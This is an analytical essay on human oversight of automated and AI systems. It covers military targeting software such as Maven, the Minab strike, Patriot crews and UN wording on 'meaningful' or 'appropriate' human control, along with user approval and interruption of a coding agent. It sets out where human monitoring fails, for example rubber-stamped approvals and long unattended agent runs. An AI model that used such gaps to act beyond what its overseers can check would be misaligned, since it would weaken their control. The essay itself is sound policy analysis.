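It remains unclear how much the software contributed. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Semafor's sources blamed people. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarizes Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review, which lists old intelligence, staffing cuts and "an overreliance on artificial intelligence". These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because software can pass on an outdated entry that some people failed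 to update and others failed to question. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of late October.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, found no evidence that early American experiments with AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm, though military officials often argue that better targeting software will spare civilians. Civilian harm rose when the technology arrived, but other things may have changed in the campaign at the same time, so the increase doesn't prove that the software caused it.

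### Laws that take review for granted

Civilian lawmakers have often required human review when governments use software, without asking whether reviewers catch the software's errors. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule it, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded from earlier research that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies require.

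He worried more that the policies might do harm by "alleviating scrutiny of government algorithms". Suppose a welfare agency buys a program that wrongly flags many honest claimants for fraud. If critics complain, the agency can point out that a caseworker reviews every flag, and keep using the program. When a claimant loses benefits, the agency can blame the caseworker.

Green reviewed policies and existing studies rather than testing reviewers himself. He also wrote before large language models entered offices, so his article doesn't measure how often caseworkers miss errors in a current model's work. A model that gives its reasons in clear prose might be easier to check, or more convincing when it is wrong. Either way, Green would have agencies show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. An agency could test this cheaply by putting known errors in caseworkers' files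 and counting how many they catch.

### Approving, auto-approving and interrupting AI agents

Overseeing AI agents is now a routine office task, and the agents' makers can record what users do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks the user to approve each action, such as running a command. Users approve 93 percent of these requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*.

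An approval rate cannot show whether a user is rubber-stamping requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 would do damage. A careful user refuses 45 of the damaging requests and 25 harmless ones. A careless user refuses 70 requests at random, including about three or four of the damaging ones. Both users approve 93 percent of the requests.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval about 20 percent of the time, while users with 750 sessions do so more than 40 percent of the time. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, at a rate of about 9 percent compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions, according to a summary of the study by jc-aiwiki.

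Anthropic describes the growing use of auto-approval as "a steady accumulation of trust". It adds that part of the growth may come from people changing the default settings to give Claude more independence as they learn what it can do. The people who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, because anyone whose early projects went badly has probably stopped using the agent.

These users have moved from in the loop to on the loop, but they may not have lost control. A programmer who approves commands one at a time may see that each is harmless but miss that the agent is solving the wrong problem, while one who watches the whole run can notice this and stop the agent. The higher interruption rate suggests that at least some experienced users are watching.

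They may well intervene less overall, even though they interrupt more often. A user who approves each action can refuse at the prompt and seldom needs to interrupt. If users refuse 7 percent of requests and a stretch of work includes three requests, about 20 percent of stretches would contain a refusal, assuming refusals are evenly spread. That is more than double the 9 percent interruption rate. However, three requests per stretch is an assumption, and many refusals may be matters of taste.

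People lose little control by approving fewer of an agent's actions when the work is short and easy to undo. Half of Claude Code's turns, the stretches of work it does before returning to the user, last 45 seconds or less, and a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. People lose more control when the agent can delete a database or email a customer, because an interruption comes too late. They also lose more when turns are long. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Few people will watch a screen attentively for that long, as the Army learned with Patriot.

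Anthropic's records cover far more people than any accident inquiry and show what those people do in their own work. But the records do not show whether an interruption prevented a mistake or spoiled a good solution. Anthropic also sells the agent and would like users to give models more freedom, so it has an interest in concluding that they now give less than the models can handle.

### Where human review has helped

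Careful human review is still useful when people are more accurate than the software, as they were with Maven. According to Pentagon data from 2024, reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The software's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

By the same arithmetic, a reviewer can make results worse as the software improves. If a later version is right 95 times in 100, an analyst who always prefers his or her own judgment brings the result back down to 84. The analyst can then improve the result only by picking out the few cases in which the software is likely to be wrong. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) similarly argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations.

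Training can teach some of this. After 2003 the Army stopped telling Patriot crews that the system was always right, showed trainees incidents like the two shootdowns, and taught them how to query the system's identifications. It also added oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch. The Defense Science Board had wanted crews to practice on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", which would also show how many errors they catch. The improvement was incomplete because the Army did not lengthen the training much and kept moving people to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley reported that crews still made mistakes like those of 2003 when later tests departed from the script.

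Hawley contrasts them with air traffic controllers, nuclear submarine crews and aircraft carrier deck crews, who manage complex and dangerous systems with very few accidents. He says they do this by staying wary even when everything seems to be working, which is hard to keep up and sometimes puts a unit at odds with the larger organization. But he would not involve a person in every decision. He thinks operators who distrust the automation and intervene too much could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles, so he wants crews who know when to leave the automation alone.

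Central Command responded to Minab by giving reviewers more help from software. It made dozens of changes with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Staff also draw on more public information and recheck planned targets before a strike. The Decoder reports that experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times made a similar suggestion, that software automatically check targets against services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person.

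This design is promising because the software gives the reviewer a specific reason to doubt a target, which nobody reading the old entry for Minab had. There are no published results yet, and some defense officials still expect deadly errors from bad intelligence. Maven cannot correct the official databases by itself, so somebody still has to change the entry after it flags a school.

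## Arguments over whether flexible wording weakens human control

The charge that new wording has weakened human control rests on four claims:

1. The newer terms are more flexible than the ones they replaced.
2. Flexible wording lets the most powerful party choose the meaning.
3. What that party does in practice then becomes the accepted standard.
4. A reassuring word such as "human" stays in the text and hides the change.

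Critics made a version of this charge at the UN. On September 1, 2026, during the GGE's last session, a side event in Geneva discussed "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", according to UNODA. The hosts were PEACEMOMO, a South Korean peace group, and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, and Stop Killer Robots sent a speaker.

The event's title also listed two other concerns, "Security Exceptions" and "Military AI Beyond Weapons", and neither depends on which adjective describes human control. The speakers compared the EU's AI Act with South Korea's AI law. Both laws exempt systems used only for defense, and putting "meaningful" back into the UN text would not change either exemption.

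### Whether the newer terms are looser

The philosopher Nathan Wood denies that diplomats retreated. Wood (2026) suggests that some states had come to see "meaningful human control" as too political, and treats "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as the latest version of the same idea. The article appeared online in November 2025, so it does not cover the later decision to remove "human" from "control".

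The older phrase, "meaningful human control", was never strict by itself. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, noted that it could refer to very different arrangements. These range from a person deliberating about a specific target before attacking to a program picking the target and giving a person a few moments to veto it.

Changes to the words around the adjective loosened the UN drafts more than the adjective itself did. "Must" became "should", and an explicit ban disappeared. In March 2026 the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked delegates to delete the word "significant" from one paragraph because it invited "unnecessarily permissive interpretations".

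Looser wording is not always worse, either. Wood argues that if "meaningful human control" requires direct control over each attack, it is a "ban in disguise". It would outlaw missile defenses that hardly anyone objects to, and might even outlaw a shell that splits into several warheads, because each warhead could count as a separate attack. This criticism fits Human Rights Watch, which openly wanted a ban, better than the NGO Article 36, which accepted that one attack may hit several objects. But it shows that critics of looser wording need to name a weapon for which the stricter level was right, such as a munition that searches farmland for an hour rather than a ship's defensive gun.

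### Who gets to choose the meaning

In September 2025, after more than a year of drafts, delegations were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Until they agree, each government applies its own interpretation of this flexible term to its own weapons. This favors governments that have autonomous weapons, because the others have no such weapons to apply their interpretation to.

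Lawyers who defend vague rules answer that the alternative is often no rule. Papic, a law professor in Belgrade, argues that indeterminate rules accommodate disagreement and so provide "at least minimal regulation" of contested issues. In Resolution 2249 of November 2015, one of Papic's examples, the Security Council unanimously called on states to take "all necessary measures" against Islamic State in Syria and Iraq, in compliance with international law, but did not say what made force lawful there. Governments that wanted to bomb Syria could cite the resolution as support, while governments that doubted this was legal could say it authorized nothing.

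The resolution shows the drawback of flexible wording as well as the benefit. The Council never settled the question it had left open, and the states with aircraft over Syria acted on their own reading of the text. The GGE's September report could also be described as "disagreement reduced to writing", to use the title of Klabbers's work on the law of treaties (*Disagreement Reduced to Writing*, 2025).

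Supporters of compromise also point out that strict wording in a treaty binds only the states that join it. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that binding international standards specific to autonomous weapons were still "virtually non-existent" in March. A strict treaty without Russia and the United States would not cover many of the most important weapons.

That is a serious objection, though a treaty can influence states that stay outside it. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines made those weapons disreputable enough that the United States, which never joined, largely stopped using them. But the effect has limits, as five European members that border Russia or its ally Belarus decided in 2025 to leave the treaty.

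### How practice sets the standard

The best-developed part of the charge comes from Ingvild Bode, a political scientist in Denmark, and several co-authors. Bode and Huelss distinguish two kinds of norm, or shared standard of appropriate behavior. Fundamental norms concern what is morally right, and governments usually debate them in public. Procedural norms concern what works efficiently and grow out of how organizations design, test and use their equipment. A procedural norm can change what a fundamental norm means. For example, a government might sincerely endorse human control in Geneva while its engineers, trying to shorten reaction times, determine what a human operator can actually do.

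Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, traces this through three kinds of system:

- Air defenses, which at least 89 states operate. Designers have automated them since the 1960s because people react too slowly to low-flying missiles. In the French Crotale system, software handles detection and tracking, and the operator has a limited time to override its choice of sensor.
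- Loitering munitions. The models designed for use against people that Bode's team examined can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours and reach targets 5 to 50 kilometers away. Most makers say that a human is in or on the loop, but many of the weapons appear able to attack without one.
- Software that supports decisions about targets. It shares the thinking with its users at several stages, so its influence is harder to locate than that of a weapon.

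A person remains involved in all three, but has less time, less understanding or less to do. Bode concludes that states have come to accept this reduced control as "appropriate" without deciding to. The Asser Institute's *DILEMA Lecture by Dr Ingvild Bode* (2021) notes that the UN debate often treats autonomous weapons as a problem of the future. This framing may have made the loss of control easier to miss.

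Some of the evidence is weaker than the theory. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defense systems but studied human-machine interaction in detail only in four that were involved in failures. Those cases show how control breaks down, but not how often it works. Not all of them involve too small a human role. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's computer correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but the crew believed it was descending. This supports Bode's point that complex systems confuse their operators, but a larger role for the crew would not obviously have saved the airliner.

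The timing also raises a problem for the claim that flexible wording weakens human control. Bode and Watts write that the lowered standard "precedes and runs parallel to" the UN talks. If engineers had been reducing the operator's role since the 1960s, the wording of 2012 or 2025 did not cause that reduction. "Meaningful" would presumably have come to mean the same thing in practice as "appropriate".

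Wording still affects how fast that happens. Other armies' practice is natural evidence of what is "appropriate", so a standard built on that word tends to loosen as practice does. A rule that somebody must be able to call off an attack does not change with practice, because an army that fields a weapon nobody can recall has broken the rule, however many other armies field one. Practice can also become stricter, as it did with the British rule in Afghanistan on monitoring Brimstone missiles until impact.

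Bode writes that the current shape of the norm "is not intentional". In Bode's view, governments could therefore correct it if they spelled out what each human is supposed to achieve and studied how working with the software helps or hinders that. They would then have to decide openly how much risk to accept in each setting. Speaking at the UN in June 2026, Bode (2026) credited the rolling text with listing specific measures to implement human judgment and control. Bode also proposed the concept of "human agency", defined as the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes. The concept describes the problem well, but as a legal term it would be as open to interpretation as the others.

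### Limits set before the launch

Defenders of flexible wording often argue that human control should not be judged by who gives the final approval. Wood compares an autonomous weapon to a thermostat. Someone who sets the temperature and leaves the room still controls the heating, even though the thermostat switches it on and off. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood holds that only the policy loop has to be under human control.

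Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon whose radar, sound and vibration sensors can distinguish tanks from cars but not from heavy farm machinery. A responsible commander could keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers have left the fields but enemy tanks are still there. Such limits have an advantage over requiring an officer to approve each target, because a tired officer may approve the eightieth target without reading the screen, while fatigue doesn't affect a boundary set in software.

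However, the limit's effectiveness depends on what the commander knows. Many farmers harvest at night, so a commander who does not know it is harvest season could set a careful rule and still hit a combine harvester.

Wood also assumes that states act in good faith, arguing that rules are pointless if they don't. But the charge that flexible wording weakens human control doesn't depend on bad faith. Suppose a commander has been sending a weapon into a square 2 kilometers on each side, keeps finding nothing, and widens the square to 10 kilometers on each side. The commander could see this as a modest change and honestly call both squares appropriate, even though the second has 25 times the area. Advance limits restrict a commander more than a last-second approval does when somebody else sets the numbers or checks them afterward, but the UN drafts don't specify any numbers.

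### A human who takes the blame

Text that keeps a human responsible can do harm if it doesn't also give that person control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame for a system's failure tends to fall on the nearest operator, even one with little power over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and in a "moral crumple zone" the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

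Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated planes, had about four minutes to regain control. Neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point they were pushing in opposite directions. News coverage concentrated on the pilots' errors, although the manufacturer had already recognized the sensor problem and begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft.

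In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognize her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking away from the road and deserved some of the blame, but had little control over the software's failure or the disabled braking.

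Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not how courts divide liability. Operators also aren't always blamed. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the software rather than the technicians. By then investigators had spent months studying the causes. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and nobody has yet examined the records.

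The GGE's principle of "human responsibility" leaves room for this, since it does not give the responsible person any power to stop an attack.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, trace the problem to lawmakers who add a person to an automated process without saying what the person is for. They identify nine possible roles. The person may be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons, protect the dignity of the people affected, or be accountable. The person may also be there to stand in for human values, slow the process down, keep a job, or help people use the system.

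The roles need different powers. Someone who corrects errors has to be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision has to understand how the system reached it but does not need the power to change it, and someone who is there to bear liability only has to be present.

The formal power to overrule software may also give people little real control. Many American states require doctors to consult a risk score before they prescribe opioids. The company behind the score insists that doctors make the decision, but a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing.

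By this test, flexibility is not the main defect of the disputed phrases. "In the loop" is fairly strict but doesn't specify what the human should achieve. The AI Act's "human oversight" is flexible, but Article 14 ties it to reducing risks, so an inspector can at least ask whether the oversight reduces them. Crootof and colleagues criticized the 2021 draft of the Act for not requiring users of a system to train the person overseeing it. The final Act requires users to assign trained people, which answers that objection but not their doubt that anyone can measure whether one overseer protects something as contested as fairness.

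Reassuring words do hide the change in some official statements, but strict words can hide things too. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions had hunted down militias in Libya without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that the operator fully performs every mission, "in line with the Man-in-the-Loop principle". According to Bode, the company had earlier advertised the same weapon as having "both autonomous and manual modes". "Man in the loop" is the strictest of the common phrases, but it did not help outsiders find out which mode was used.

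### How "reasonable care" got its content

Negligence law has used a vague standard for far longer. People must take "reasonable care" not to harm others, and no statute could list everything this requires. Industry practice seems the obvious guide to what is reasonable, and critics fear it will also determine what counts as "appropriate" human control.

An American court refused to follow that guide in 1932. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey four years earlier. Neither had a working radio, so their crews missed the storm warnings. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, so the owners could reasonably say that they had followed common practice. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway. He reasoned that a whole industry might lag behind, and that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".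 The standard of "reasonable care" could therefore require more than common practice without any change in its wording.

For decades, courts applied the same standard differently to doctors. In 1957 an English judge told a jury that a doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what the doctor had done. Doctors' own practice therefore largely set the standard, whereas judges had the final say in the tug case. That changed in 1997, when the House of Lords held that judges could reject a medical practice that did not stand up to logic.

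Hand could raise the standard only because the cargo owners could sue, the tug company had to answer them, and witnesses could establish what the weather broadcasts had said and which tugs carried radios. If any of these had been missing, tug owners would have gone on deciding for themselves what was reasonable.

### Which checks exist for weapons and for civilian AI

The law of war requires attackers to take "feasible precautions" to spare civilians, a standard similar to reasonable care. The CCW's first protocols, from 1980, defined feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including military ones. In 1996, governments made this more precise for mines by listing what an army has to consider, such as a minefield's long-term effect on local people, the use of fences and warnings, and the available alternatives. They also agreed to report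 every year on how they were carrying out the rules. This is the best evidence for the view that negotiators can agree on a vague term and make it more precise later. It happened within the same convention that now deals with autonomous weapons, under the same consensus rule.

Outside judges have also occasionally made flexible wording more specific. In 2004 an arbitration commission in The Hague ruled on bombs that Eritrean aircraft had dropped near a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekelle while attacking the airport. It accepted that Eritrea had not aimed at the civilians, and that inexperienced crews might have loaded the wrong data into the aiming computers. It still held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. But the commission existed only because the two countries had agreed to it in a peace deal, and it ruled six years after the attack. Most armies never have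 to defend their idea of what is feasible to anyone outside their own government.

| Check | Autonomous weapons | Civilian AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Rare, and between states usually only by consent | People can sue, and the EU's highest court has already interpreted "solely" |
| Reporting | US reports to Congress; no duty specific to these weapons to report to other states | System logs, once the duties on high-risk AI apply |
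| Inspection | Governments review their own weapons | Data protection authorities now, AI Act authorities as well from December 2027 |
| Shared practice | Decades of it in air defense, much of it secret | Still forming, with the technical standard on oversight unfinished |

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I could serve as a check on governments because, as Stop Killer Robots reminded delegates, it requires states to review new weapons for legality. Wood's defense of weapons without live supervision relies on states making a reasonable effort to do so. The protocol doesn't bind countries that haven't joined it, including the United States and Israel, although the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own rules. States seldom publish their reviews, so one state's careful reading of "human control" rarely becomes a standard that others can be held to.

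People affected by civilian AI have most of the legal recourse the cargo owners had. A rejected loan applicant can complain, a regulator can demand the records, and a judge can rule that a credit score determined the outcome, whatever the bank says. A vague term such as "meaningful human involvement" is therefore likely to acquire a more definite meaning over time, though not necessarily one that favors the applicant.

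Of the four checks, only shared practice already operates everywhere for autonomous weapons, and Bode blames it for the decline. When the GGE starts drafting in 2027, it could copy the annual reports and the list of considerations from the mines protocol without first settling whether control should be "meaningful", "appropriate" or "human". Governments would then have to tell each other how large an area they let a weapon search and for how long, and other armies would also have to find those limits appropriate.
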